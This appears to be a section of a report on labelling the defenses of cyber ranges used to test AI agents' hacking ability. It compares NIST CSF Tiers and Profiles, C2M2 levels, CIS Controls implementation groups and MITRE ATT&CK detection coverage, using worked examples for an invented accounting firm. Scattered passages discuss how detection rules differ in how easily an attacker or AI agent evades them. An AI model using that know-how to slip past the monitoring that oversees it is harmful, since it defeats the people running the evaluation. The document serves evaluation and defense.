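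Organizations may also rewrite the Tier descriptions or replace them with their own. Some users turn the Tiers into a numerical score. The security company Expel's *How to get started with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* recommends scoring all 106 subcategories on the Tier scale, in whole and half points. But NIST advises that Tiers give a better picture of an organization's practices at the level of Functions or categories, or overall. A "2" from Expel's method is quite different evidence from a "Tier 2" that a board chose in a meeting. So a survey of organizations' scores would help only if it used one set of descriptions and also recorded the state of each network.

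NIST's guide lets organizations rewrite the tier descriptions, so an AI laboratory could define Tier 2 for ranges as, say, "current patches and central logs, but no one reading alerts". Readers would assume that the range matched companies at Tier 2, though the two would share only the name. Without suitable data, even "typical of Tier 2" is just the builders' impression of such companies.

### A Profile for a range

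NIST's technical projects map technology to outcomes, not to Tiers. The concept paper describes projects that map the security features of particular systems to the CSF outcomes they support. One draft mapping covers zero trust architecture, an approach to network design that doesn't trust a user or device merely for being inside the network. CISA supported more mappings like it. An evaluator can do something similar for a range by writing a Current Profile limited to Protect, Detect and Respond.

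These three Functions have 46 subcategories. About ten make little sense on a typical range, including staff training, physical access, protection from environmental threats and notifying outside parties of an incident. Under NIST's guide to Profiles, organizations should include the outcomes that apply to their use case and document their reasons as needed, so an evaluator can leave these subcategories out and explain why.

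Take the invented accounting firm with its 12 machines, and combine the defenses of its unwatched and locked-down versions. Suppose also that the mail server is five months behind on patches. Six lines of its Profile could look like this:

| Subcategory | Outcome | Score | Evidence from the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-03 | Authentication of users, services and hardware | Achieved | Every account and connection requires credentials; no multi-factor authentication |
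| PR.PS-02 | Maintenance and replacement of software | Partly | 11 of 12 machines have current patches |
| PR.PS-04 | Log records available for monitoring | Achieved | All 12 machines send logs to a central server |
| PR.IR-01 | Protection of networks from unauthorized access | Partly | Tax server restricted; the other 11 machines accept connections from anywhere on the network |
| DE.CM-09 | Monitoring of machines, software and data | Partly | EDR raises alerts on all 12 machines; nobody reads them |
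| RS.MI-01 | Containment of incidents | Not achieved | EDR doesn't block anything; no active defender |

The three-point score is invented too. A Current Profile has to describe how fully the organization achieves each outcome, but NIST doesn't prescribe a format. Some outcomes also need a fixed threshold to be scored on a cyber range. Under PR.PS-02, maintenance should be "commensurate with risk", but a fictional firm has no risk appetite to compare it with. The evaluator could substitute a rule such as "all security patches more than 30 days old are installed" and publish it with the score.

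The evidence column matters more than the score. The firm fully achieves PR.AA-03 with passwords alone, because the outcome doesn't mention multi-factor authentication. A score of "partly" is even vaguer. On PR.IR-01, it would fit both this firm, which has one restricted server, and a network with a single forgotten opening between two otherwise separate zones.

With the evidence included, the Profile serves one of the main purposes of a label fairly well, which is to help readers connect a change in results to a change in defenses. If the evaluator added an analyst who read alerts and isolated machines, the last two lines would change and the first four would not. If the model's success rate then fell, a reader could see which defenses had probably caused the drop.

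Adding up the lines of a Profile would give a misleading grade. NIST states that the order and size of the Core's parts don't imply their importance, and a simple total over the three Functions would give Protect twice the weight of Detect only because NIST divided it more finely. A Profile therefore doesn't replace the Tiers as a scale. An evaluator who wants more specific requirements could attach safeguards from the CIS Controls to each outcome.

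To compare laboratories, evaluators would have to agree on subcategories and thresholds. The framework already has a suitable format, the Community Profile, which is a published set of outcomes for organizations with a shared interest, technology or use case. AISI, CAISI and the main AI developers could write one for cyber ranges, but they would need to agree on how much of each range's configuration to disclose.

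### How the C2M2 indicator levels compare

The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, Version 2.1* (2022), or C2M2, is explicitly a maturity model, with levels tied to specific practices. It contains 356 practices in ten domains, such as access management, monitoring and incident response. An organization gets a separate maturity indicator level (MIL) from 0 to 3 in each domain. The levels are cumulative, so MIL2 also requires all the MIL1 practices. A practice counts once the organization has fully or largely implemented it.

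As the level rises, practices become more complete or advanced, which the department calls the approach progression. In the access domain, for example, MIL2 requires multi-factor authentication or another stronger form of login for high-risk accounts, and MIL3 requires multi-factor authentication for all access where feasible. Practices also become more established, which is called the management progression. MIL2 adds documented procedures and adequate resources, and MIL3 adds policies, assigned responsibilities, skilled staff and regular evaluation.

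An assessor could observe much more of the approach progression than of the NIST Tiers. In a range's settings, the assessor could find evidence of at least seven of the ten practices for identities and authentication, including password rules, limits on administrator accounts and multi-factor authentication. The management practices, like the Tiers, are harder to observe.

The cumulative rule makes this problem severe, because a range without documented procedures and resources can't reach MIL2 in any domain. A strict assessor might not even award MIL1 for access, because that level includes physical controls such as locks and entry logs. A range with multi-factor authentication on every account would then get MIL0, unless the assessor counted the locks on the evaluator's own server room.

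The same strictness gives a more sensible result for monitoring. MIL1 requires logging on important machines and at least occasional review of log data and alerts. The invented accounting firm has central logs, which C2M2 doesn't require until MIL2, but it stays at MIL0 because nobody reviews the logs or alerts.

An evaluator could still use C2M2's approach practices by listing the ones a range meets in each domain, such as "all authentication practices through MIL2 that are testable on a range". That wording is clumsy, but shortening it to "MIL2" would imply that the range has procedures and staff it lacks.

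## Can CIS Controls implementation groups rate a test environment?

Unlike NIST's Tiers, the CIS Controls are specific enough to test on a range. But an implementation group, the closest thing the Controls have to a level, also covers staff training and written procedures, which a range doesn't have. An evaluator can check a group's safeguards one by one, but should be careful about labeling a range with the group's name.

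### The controls and the three groups

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) maintains the Controls, a prioritized list of protective measures. CIS (2024) published version 8.1 in June 2024, and it was still current in November 2026, when CIS was releasing new mappings between it and other frameworks. It has 18 controls, each on a subject such as account management or data recovery, with 153 safeguards in total. According to CIS, volunteer experts sorted the safeguards into three implementation groups by cost and difficulty. Each group includes the ones before it.

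| Group | New safeguards | Total | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG1 | 56 | 56 | Monthly patching, multi-factor authentication for administrators, log collection, anti-malware software, backups |
| IG2 | 74 | 130 | Central logs, weekly log review, traffic filtering between parts of the network, penetration tests |
| IG3 | 23 | 153 | EDR or similar software that blocks intrusions, separate machines for administrative work, monthly tuning of alerts |

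Many CIS safeguards include a numeric threshold. CIS tells organizations to install operating system and application updates at least monthly, whereas NIST tells them to maintain software "commensurate with risk". IG1 also includes disabling accounts after 45 days without use and, as best practice, a minimum password length of 14 characters, or 8 with multi-factor authentication. An evaluator therefore has to invent far fewer thresholds than when writing a NIST Profile.

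### A group is a recommendation

According to CIS, an organization's implementation group depends on its risk profile and resources. The group shows which safeguards the organization should have, not which ones it has. CIS describes the typical IG1 organization as small or medium-sized, with little security expertise and mostly employee and financial information. Such a company is in IG1 whether it has implemented 5 or 50 of the group's 56 safeguards.

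The phrase "an IG1 range" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean a range that imitates a small company or one that runs all 56 IG1 safeguards. Only the second meaning describes the range's defenses, and probably no range could meet it in full because eight of the safeguards are staff training.

The implementation groups are cumulative, so a range that fails IG1 also fails IG2 and IG3. On a strict reading, AISI's Zero Energy would fail IG1 because it had no employees to train, even though it had a dedicated workstation for administrators, which CIS doesn't ask for until IG3. An evaluator who reported only the highest completed group would give Zero Energy the same result as a network with no defenses.

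### Which IG1 safeguards can a range show?

The table sorts the 56 safeguards into three groups. A safeguard is testable if an assessor could check its main requirement on the machines on the day of the test. It needs staff or time if it consists of documents, training or repeated reviews. It has no counterpart if it protects something that a typical range doesn't contain.

| Subject (control numbers) | Testable | Needs staff or time | No counterpart |
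|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and software inventories (1, 2) | 1: software still supported | 4 | 0 |
| Data protection (3) | 1: permissions on files | 4 | 1: encryption of portable devices |
| Secure configuration (4) | 4: firewalls on servers and desktops, secure administration, default accounts | 2 | 1: automatic screen locks |
| Accounts and access (5, 6) | 6: passwords, unused accounts, administrator accounts, three uses of multi-factor authentication | 3 | 0 |
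| Patching and network equipment (7, 12) | 3: operating systems, applications, network devices | 2 | 0 |
| Logging (8) | 2: collection, storage | 1 | 0 |
| Browsers, email and malware (9, 10) | 4: supported browsers, web address filtering, anti-malware software and its updates | 0 | 1: removable media |
| Backups (11) | 3: automatic backups, their protection, an isolated copy | 1 | 0 |
| Staff training (14) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
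| Service providers (15) | 0 | 0 | 1: list of providers |
| Incident response (17) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 28 | 4 |

Some of these decisions are debatable, and another assessor might move three or four safeguards between columns. For example, an assessor can check whether a virtual desktop locks its screen after 15 minutes, but the lock mainly stops people from using an unattended computer in person, which can't happen with a virtual desktop. The builders of a range have a list of its machines, but the inventory that CIS describes also names each machine's owner and department, and staff review it twice a year.

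The most important safeguard that a range can't demonstrate is probably 4.1, a documented process for configuring machines securely, because a range contains only the settings that such a process would produce. CIS also publishes the Benchmarks, detailed configuration guides for more than 100 products, and a tool that checks machines against them. An evaluator could report how closely the range's machines conform to the relevant Benchmarks, which would be better evidence of hardening than a document written for a fictional company.

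### Applicable, present, verified

An assessor can score each safeguard by asking three questions in order:

1. Is it applicable? The range has to contain whatever the safeguard protects, and the safeguard has to be something that can run during a test. The assessor records a reason for every exclusion.
2. Is it present? The design documents or configuration files have to show the safeguard on every machine it covers.
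3. Did a test verify it? The assessor does something on the running range that would have had a different result if the safeguard were missing.

For the third question, the assessor might try to log in as an administrator without the second factor, restore a file from a backup, or compare installed software with the manufacturers' current releases. The CIS assessment specification lists the data needed to measure each safeguard and explains how to process the data and calculate the result.

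The separate third step is worth the work because a network can differ from its design, as Zero Energy did with its misconfigured router.

The rule gives no credit for partial coverage, unlike CIS's method. CIS scores each safeguard from 1 to 5 in its assessment software and converts the score to a percentage, so patches on 11 of 12 machines might earn 75%. Partial credit makes sense for a company tracking progress over a year. On a range, the twelfth machine may be the one the attacker needs, so the safeguard should be marked as failed, with a note that one machine was unpatched.

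### Scoring the accounting firm

We can reuse the invented accounting firm from the NIST Profile, with the same defenses, and also assume that the range has no internet connection and no backups.

Three of the 24 testable safeguards don't apply because the network is closed, which leaves 21. The three are filtering of malicious web addresses, multi-factor authentication for remote access, and multi-factor authentication for applications exposed to the internet.

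Nine of these safeguards are absent. The mail server is five months behind on patches, so it fails both patching safeguards, and administrators log in with only a password. The mail and file servers and the desktops accept connections from anywhere on the network, so the firm fails the server and desktop firewall safeguards. The three backup safeguards are missing, and the EDR software can't update itself.

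The other 12 are documented as present, but tests verify only 10 of them. A network switch still accepts the manufacturer's default password, and the receptionist's account can open a folder of client files that should be restricted to accountants.

| Class | In IG1 | Applicable | Present | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testable | 24 | 21 | 12 | 10 |
| Needs staff or time | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No counterpart | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
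| Total | 56 | 21 | 12 | 10 |

The network passed 10 of 21, but the score gives every failure equal weight. If the receptionist can access a tax record, the agent can reach its goal with its first command, and the other ten failures hardly matter. A network that passed 20 could easily be less secure than one that passed 15. The list of failures is therefore more useful than the total, just as the evidence column was in the NIST Profile.

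### What "not applicable" does to the score

The score depends heavily on which safeguards the assessor leaves out. The last column below shows the same firm after an engineer has fixed all 11 failures.

| Safeguards counted | Now | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 10 of 56 (18%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Without the 7 that protect something the range lacks | 10 of 49 (20%) | 21 of 49 (43%) |
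| Also without the 28 that need staff or time | 10 of 21 (48%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| Also without backups and anti-malware updates | 10 of 17 (59%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |

After the fixes, one evaluator could report that the range fully meets IG1, while another evaluator looking at the same machines could report that it meets well under half of IG1.

CIS's guidance doesn't settle the question. In an FAQ on its self-assessment tool, CIS (2021) wrote that a control marked "not-applicable" doesn't count against the organization. In the Pro version, however, the same choice lowers the score, and users must switch a safeguard off to exclude it from the calculation (CIS, 2023).

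The third row is the most sensible for a range. The 28 organizational safeguards can't change during a test that lasts hours, and counting them as failures would make every range look poorly defended. The fourth row excludes too much. The firm's lack of backups is an ordinary failure, even when the attacker's goal is to copy a file, because the builders could have made some. A closed network could also have its own server for anti-malware updates. Evaluators should settle the exclusions before scoring so they aren't tempted to exclude whatever the range fails.

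A fair label for the firm before the fixes would be "IG1 testable safeguards: 10 of 21 verified; 3 excluded because the network is closed; 32 not assessed", followed by the list of failures. "IG1" alone would be shorter, but it would imply that the fictional company has trained its staff.

### The Community Defense Model

CIS also publishes figures that seem to show how well IG1 works against attackers. They come from its Community Defense Model, which links safeguards to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. CIS (2020) described the steps when it released the first version:

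1. CIS chose five important types of attack, using Verizon's annual report on data breaches and other sources.
2. For each type, it listed the techniques an attacker needs. CIS calls this list an attack pattern.
3. For each technique, it went through the countermeasures in ATT&CK and identified the safeguards that provide them.
4. It then worked out how much of each pattern the safeguards covered.

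For version 2.0, CIS made the links more exact by counting only the particular techniques that a safeguard could mitigate or detect. CIS (2021) reported these shares for IG1:

| Type of attack | Share of techniques that IG1 defends against |
|---|---|
| Malware | 77% |
| Ransomware | 78% |
| Web application hacking | 86% |
| Misuse by insiders | 86% |
| Targeted intrusions | 83% |

Across all five types combined, IG1 covers 77% of the techniques, and the full set of 153 safeguards covers 91%. Of all the techniques in ATT&CK, IG1 covers 74% and the full set covers 86%.

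Experts produced these percentages by comparing two lists. CIS didn't attack networks that had IG1 in place and count how often the attacks failed, so the percentages shouldn't be read as success rates. The share for targeted intrusions is higher than the share for malware, which as success rates would mean that basic hygiene works better against a determined intruder than against common malware. That is very hard to believe, since CIS designed IG1 to stop "general, non-targeted attacks".

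The share of techniques that safeguards block also can't be converted into a chance of stopping an attack. Suppose an attack has five stages, with ten techniques available at each. Safeguards that block eight techniques at every stage cover 80% of the total but leave the attacker two ways through each stage. Safeguards that block all ten techniques at one stage and 30 of the 40 elsewhere also cover 80%, but they stop every attack.

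A safeguard may also protect only weakly against a technique it is mapped to. Patching, for example, protects against known flaws but not against the previously unknown ones that GPT-6 Astra found in OpenAI's tests. If a technique counts as covered because logs would record it, that coverage means little in IG1, which doesn't require anyone to read the logs.

CIS acknowledges some of these limits in Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*, noting that no safeguard can defend against certain techniques and that basic process safeguards such as inventories may not appear in ATT&CK as defenses even though other safeguards depend on them. In *Blueprint for Ransomware Defense*, McIntosh and Stocchetti (2022) selected 40 IG1 safeguards for small companies and cited the model's result that these cover over 70% of ransomware techniques. They added that the real effect depends on how well a company implements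 the safeguards and how determined its attackers are.

Version 3.0 of the model may help with the problem of stages. CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026) announced it for release in 2026, with an analysis of when in an attack each safeguard would stop the attacker. That would still be an analytic mapping, so an evaluator shouldn't write that a range with IG1 "stops 83% of targeted intrusions". Whether organizations with more safeguards suffer fewer incidents is a separate question that needs data on real breaches.

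The model can help testers choose what to test. Its highest-ranked safeguard against all five types of attack is 4.1, the configuration process that a range can't show directly. This is another reason to check a range's settings against the Benchmarks.

### Strong on hardening, weak on detection and response

IG1 describes the hardening of individual machines and accounts well. Of its 24 testable safeguards, 13 concern patches, accounts, logins, file permissions or firewalls, and an assessor can check each directly on the machines.

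Implementation groups can also help compare a range's patching with that of real organizations. CIS (2026) cites Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed only 26% of critical vulnerabilities in 2025 and took a median of 43 days to resolve them. A range that meets IG1's monthly patching safeguards is therefore probably better patched than many live networks. The comparison is inexact because Verizon measured how long organizations took to fix particular flaws, while CIS specifies how often to install updates.

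Even on hardening, IG1 has a large gap, because dividing the network into zones and filtering the traffic between them are IG2 safeguards. The accounting firm gets no IG1 credit for restricting its tax server, even though the same restriction did much to protect the locked-down version of the network. An evaluator should also score the testable safeguards in IG2 and IG3, and report each group separately so that a failure in IG1 doesn't hide the results for the other two.

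Detection is much weaker. IG1 contains nothing from Control 13, which covers network monitoring. McIntosh and Stocchetti left detection safeguards out of their selection because they considered them too complex for small companies, and advised those companies to hire a security provider instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Blueprint for Ransomware Defense Mapped to NIST CSF 2.0* (2025), a later mapping of the same 40 safeguards, lists two under Detect: collecting logs and running anti-malware software. The accounting firm passes both, because the safeguard for anti-malware software doesn't require it to block anything.

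The higher groups add monitoring tools but few requirements for how well they must work. IG2 includes central alerting and intrusion detection, and IG3 adds software that blocks intrusions. An assessor can confirm that each tool is installed and running, but the safeguards set no minimum for the share of attacks the tools should catch and no maximum for the number of false alarms. Detection coverage measured against ATT&CK is a better way to describe how well the tools work.

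The implementation groups don't measure response speed. The clearest example is IG2's weekly log review, because an AI agent can finish an attack in a few hours, well before the next review. Control 17's nine incident response safeguards cover roles, plans, contacts, exercises and reviews, but none sets a time limit for isolating a machine. A company could implement all 153 safeguards and still have nobody who acts as fast as the analyst in the watched version of the accounting firm.

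## What does MITRE ATT&CK detection coverage measure, and how is it calculated?

Detection coverage is the percentage of a stated set of attacker behaviors that a network's monitoring would detect. It describes how well monitoring tools work, which the CIS Controls do not specify. The percentage depends heavily on which behaviors are in the set and what counts as detection, so two evaluators could correctly calculate 4% and 51% for the same network.

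### The ATT&CK catalog

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of behavior from real attacks. The part of the catalog that covers company networks has three levels:

- A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, such as keeping access to a machine after it restarts.
- A technique is a way of achieving that aim, such as making the machine run a program on a schedule.
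- A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, such as using the scheduler built into Windows.

Version 20, from October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

The catalog also contains advice for defenders. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that version 18 replaced the old detection notes with detection strategies and analytics. A detection strategy is a general approach to detecting a technique or sub-technique. An analytic is more specific logic for one platform, such as Windows, though people also commonly use the term for any detection rule. Version 20 has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics, or nearly one strategy for each technique and sub-technique. They help protect a network only after someone turns them into working rules and supplies the logs those rules need.

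The catalog changes often enough to affect a coverage figure. NVISO's *DeTT&CT* (2022) counted 188 techniques, so a network that detected 100 of them would have scored 53% then. Against today's 227 techniques, the same 100 would give a score of 44%. MITRE also changes the tactics, and in April 2026 it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Evaluators should therefore give the ATT&CK version with any coverage figure.

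### Five meanings of "covered"

People use "coverage" for at least five different stages. Suppose an attacker on the fictional accounting firm's network creates a new administrator account on the tax server.

| Stage | What happens at the firm |
|---|---|
| Activity recorded | The tax server writes a log entry about the new account |
| Activity searchable | The entry reaches the central log server with the account name and time, so an analyst could find it |
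| Alert raised | A rule flags the new account without anyone having to search |
| Alert correctly explained | The alert identifies a new administrator account that an intruder could use to return |
| Action taken | An analyst or an automated system disables the account |

A network can easily stop at one of the early stages. In *You Can't Detect What You Can't See*, Mitropoulos describes an analyst who spent hours searching a web proxy's logs for file hashes (short codes that identify files), which those logs never contain. He also describes a client who complained about missed activity but had never forwarded the logs from the affected systems.

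Recording also takes much less effort than the later stages. TrustedSec, a security company, counted the ATT&CK techniques that each type of log data could help detect. Logs of newly started programs alone related to 452 techniques, a count that must include sub-techniques. A range with only that log source could appear to cover most of the catalog, even if it had no alerting rules.

### The formula and a worked case

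For any one stage, coverage is a weighted share of the chosen techniques:

$$C = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if technique $i$ reaches the stage and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the technique's weight. If all the weights are equal, coverage is the number of techniques that reach the stage divided by the total number of techniques in the set.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator chooses 20 techniques that an attacker could plausibly use to get from the starting position to the goal of a range. The network records 14 of them, raises alerts on 9 and acts on 4.

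| Stage | Techniques | Share of the 20 | Share of all 227 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recorded | 14 | 70% | 6% |
| Activity searchable | 12 | 60% | 5% |
| Alert raised | 9 | 45% | 4% |
| Alert correctly explained | 6 | 30% | 3% |
| Action taken | 4 | 20% | 2% |

The last column counts the other 207 techniques as undetected, although nobody tested them and many couldn't occur on the range. Another evaluator might count the 115 ATT&CK techniques tagged in the rules of the range's EDR product and report 51% coverage of the catalog. The 4% and 51% figures have the same denominator and describe the same machines, but neither is a good predictor of what would happen if someone attacked this network.

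Weights can also change the figure a lot. Suppose the evaluator gives a weight of 3 to five techniques especially important for reaching the goal and a weight of 1 to the other 15, for a total of 30. If the nine alerts include only one of the important techniques, coverage is 11/30, or 37%. If they include four, it is 17/30, or 57%. Weights make sense when some techniques matter more, but choosing them is a judgment call, so an evaluator who uses them should also publish the unweighted figure.

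The choice of the 20 techniques matters more than the arithmetic. If the range has a planted path, the set could include the techniques on that path and some plausible alternatives. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to choose techniques based on the machines, the starting position and the goal. Either way, the evaluator should fix the set before testing, as with the exclusions in a CIS score.

### Scoring visibility and detection with DeTT&CT

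DeTT&CT, a free tool that began at the Dutch bank Rabobank, lets security teams separate the early stages by scoring visibility and detection on different scales. Visibility, scored from 0 to 4, is whether the team has enough good log data to find evidence of a technique. Detection, scored from -1 to 5, is how well the team's rules identify the technique.

In Mitropoulos's examples, a visibility score of 3 might mean that the logs show which programs started but not what instructions they received, and a detection score of 3 means that a rule works against known patterns but probably misses disguised versions. He thinks most organizations score around 3 for their best-covered techniques and much lower for the rest. DeTT&CT also scores the log data on five criteria, including how many of the relevant machines supply it and how long the organization keeps it.

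In NVISO's example of a DeTT&CT heat map, a technique needs four types of log data and the team has two, so the tool puts the technique in the 26–50% band. A reader could easily mistake this share of the needed log data for the share of attacks the team would notice. In *DeTT&CT*, his introduction to the tool he co-created, Bakker calls these automatic scores a rough overview and says teams still need to score visibility by hand. They also score detection by hand. An evaluator could use the visibility and detection scores to plan a range's monitoring, but both are the team's own estimates.

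### How hard is a detection to avoid?

Two rules for the same technique can differ greatly in how easily an attacker avoids them. In 2023, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released a scale for this called Summiting the Pyramid. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, trace it to David Bianco's Pyramid of Pain, which ranks the things defenders can look for by how much trouble it causes attackers to change them. The scale has five levels:

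| Level | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Details that change easily, such as a file name |
| 2 | Features of a tool the attacker brings |
| 3 | Features of a tool already on the network |
| 4 | Behavior that some ways of carrying out the technique require |
| 5 | Behavior that every way of carrying out the technique requires |

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense explains that the scale also has three columns for where the signal comes from, because an attacker can tamper with some data sources more easily than others.

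A level 5 rule can still be a poor one. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) separates robustness, or how hard a signal is to evade, from precision, or how well it distinguishes attacks from normal activity. For example, an attacker may be unable to avoid starting a program, but employees start programs all day. In February, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) published a method for handling techniques that closely resemble ordinary work. It involves finding the minimum log data needed to detect them and scoring how confident a defender can be that the activity is malicious.

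Robustness is probably more important in tests of AI agents than in tests with a fixed script, because an agent that fails with one tool can write another within minutes. A level 1 rule may not recognize the new tool.

### The ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE also tests commercial detection products in its ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2018. Its staff imitate a known attacker group step by step on a network where a vendor has installed its product. The network is effectively a cyber range, but MITRE keeps the attack the same and varies the defenses, whereas an AI evaluator usually does the reverse.

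MITRE puts the product's response to each step into a category. For much of the program's history, the main categories have been:

- None: no evidence of the step.
- Telemetry: recorded data, but no alert.
- General: an alert that something suspicious happened.
- Tactic: an alert that also identifies the attacker's aim.
- Technique: an alert that also identifies the method.

Telemetry roughly matches the recorded and searchable stages, General matches a raised alert, and Tactic and Technique match a correctly explained alert. A vendor that counts everything above None can advertise a very high score. According to IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, one step in the 2021 round could produce several detections, so the total could exceed the number of steps.

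The same article calls the program an open-book test. MITRE names the attacker group months in advance, and vendors may adjust their products during the test, with a note in the results. MITRE has also changed its measures several times, so a 2021 result isn't comparable with one from 2025. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a product that did well will have the same coverage on a range.

MITRE reports that William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates in 2024. For 2025, MITRE put more emphasis on alerts reliable enough for security teams to use. It published the results that December without ranking the vendors.

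Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that only 11 vendors took part in that round, down from 19 in 2024. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew, and SecurityWeek reports that they cited the resources the program takes. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, MITRE's Charles Clancy conceded that the organization doesn't always get the difficulty right. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos joined a UK program from the testing company SE Labs in September 2026. Published product results may therefore become even harder to compare.

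### What do products' coverage figures mean?

The most detailed independent study of coverage as a metric is *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected detection rules from three commercial products in October 2022. They counted a technique as covered if at least one rule was tagged with it, and compared the totals with the 191 techniques in ATT&CK version 11.

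| Product | Tagged rules | Techniques covered | Covered by high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 (55%) | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 (52%) | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 (48%) | 26% |

The last column includes only rules that the vendor gave a high risk score. This score combines how damaging the activity would be with how likely it is to be a real attack. Analysts are less likely to look at alerts from the other rules, so about half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage may have little practical value. Sigma, a crowdsourced set of 2,195 rules, covered 79% of techniques, but it also lost coverage when the researchers removed its less critical rules.

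All three commercial products lacked rules for the same 53 of the 191 techniques, so a network running all three would have covered at most 138, or 72%. Three of the researchers read the descriptions of the missing techniques to find out why. For 21, the available detection methods were ineffective, often because they would cause too many false alarms. Another 13 targeted systems other than the individual machines these products monitor, and 8 took place on third parties' platforms, such as social media. Full coverage of the catalog is not a sensible goal for an endpoint product, and even less so for a range with no internet connection.

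Virkud and colleagues also checked whether the vendors used tags consistently, by comparing rules for 37 threats, such as particular malware or attacker groups, that at least two products named. No two products shared a technique tag for 19 of these threats, and the tags matched completely for only one. Some differences may arise because the rules detect different parts of an attack. But Splunk and Elastic tagged two nearly identical rules differently, one as data theft and the other as remote control of a machine.

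The study is strong evidence against comparing products by their tags. It is much weaker evidence about how well the products detect attacks, because the researchers analyzed rules and didn't run any attacks. A rule might miss a technique it is tagged with or detect one it isn't tagged with.

Other studies reached similar conclusions from different data. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) analyzed several rounds of MITRE's tests and found that alerting had improved significantly over the years, but how well products recorded the same technique varied greatly between rounds. It concluded that a technique is too broad a unit and suggested counting the different ways of carrying out each one. MITRE's own researchers have since moved toward this more detailed approach. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144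 Sigma rules and found that ATT&CK tags alone don't show the depth or quality of detection.

Coverage also seems to be lower in working organizations than in vendors' libraries. The security company CardinalOps found that companies' central alerting systems missed 79% of ATT&CK techniques, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*. CardinalOps sells help with this problem and measured coverage against the whole ATT&CK catalog, so its figure probably overstates the gap.

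### Three objections to coverage figures

SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) argues that one test case isn't enough to evaluate coverage, because a technique has many forms and catching one doesn't mean catching the others. The security company Picus found the same problem with blocking, which is a different outcome from detection. In its simulations on real companies' networks, defenses blocked one credential-theft tool 94% of the time when it used its best-known method, but 17% and 3% of the time when it used two less familiar ones, according to Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026).

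The reply is to count the forms. Feffer calls this implementation coverage: if a technique has eight known forms and the rules detect two, the result is 2/8. In the formula, $d_i$ becomes 0.25 instead of 1. Suppose the evaluator of the invented range tests four forms of each of the 20 techniques, or 80 in total, and 18 of them raise alerts. The alerts are spread over nine techniques, and only two of those raise an alert in all four forms. Coverage is then:

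- 45% if one detected form is enough (9 of 20 techniques)
- 23% if every form counts equally (18 of 80 forms)
- 10% if the network has to detect all four forms (2 of 20 techniques)

This mostly answers the objection, but no list of forms is complete. MITRE's researchers built theirs from ATT&CK's examples and an existing library of tests, and a capable AI agent may well devise a form that is in neither. Robustness levels help because a level 5 rule should also catch unlisted forms.

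Another objection is that coverage ignores false alarms. A rule that raised an alert whenever any program started would detect many techniques, but nobody could use it. Evaluators can also measure alerts during normal activity. AV-Comparatives (2026), a product-testing organization, does this by running harmless administrative work alongside a 14-stage simulated attack. It also reports immediate alerts separately from data that an analyst would have to investigate.

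On a range without employees, an evaluator would need to simulate logins, file transfers, software updates and maintenance for long enough to get a meaningful count. An evaluator who doesn't do this should state that the range had no background activity.

The third objection is that anyone can claim coverage without testing it. Virkud and colleagues counted tags, DeTT&CT scores come from the team's judgment, and CIS's Community Defense Model compares lists of safeguards and techniques. A count of rules would also include those that could never fire because of problems such as missing log fields. CardinalOps found that these made up 13% of companies' rules on average.

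This objection has the best reply because tests are easy to run on a range. The evaluator can carry out each form of each technique, check whether an alert appears, and then restore the machines. A company can't do this as freely on the systems it needs for business. The builders may still write rules to fit the tests, as vendors can in MITRE's program, so someone else should choose at least some of the forms and keep them private until the rules are final.

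### Which figure should an AI evaluation report?

An AI evaluation should report tested alert coverage, which is the share of a stated set of techniques that raised an alert when someone carried them out on the running range. Counting techniques that were only logged is too generous, because an agent can finish an attack before anyone searches the logs. An alert that correctly explains the activity helps a human analyst, but the explanation matters less if an automated system isolates any machine with a serious alert. Action taken on an alert is a separate subject, since it depends on who responds and how fast.

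The entry for the invented range could read, "Alerts fired for 9 of 20 techniques in at least one tested form, and for 18 of 80 forms. The calculation used equal weights and ATT&CK version 20. The set of techniques was fixed before testing. There were 6 false alarms a day with simulated office activity." The evaluator should also publish the list of techniques, or the number under each tactic if the full list would reveal the planted path.

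A detection coverage figure would add little for The Last Ones, which presumably raised no alerts. It would be much more useful for Zero Energy and CyScenarioBench, which had security tools running. If a model got through either one, readers could tell whether it had evaded good monitoring or whether the monitoring would have missed most attackers.

Even a well-tested coverage figure measures only detection. The locked-down version of the accounting firm stopped far more attempts than the unwatched version, even though it would have 0% alert coverage and the unwatched version could have 100%. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes a similar problem at two real organizations that CISA's testers attacked. One security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the testers still gained domain-level control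 at both organizations.

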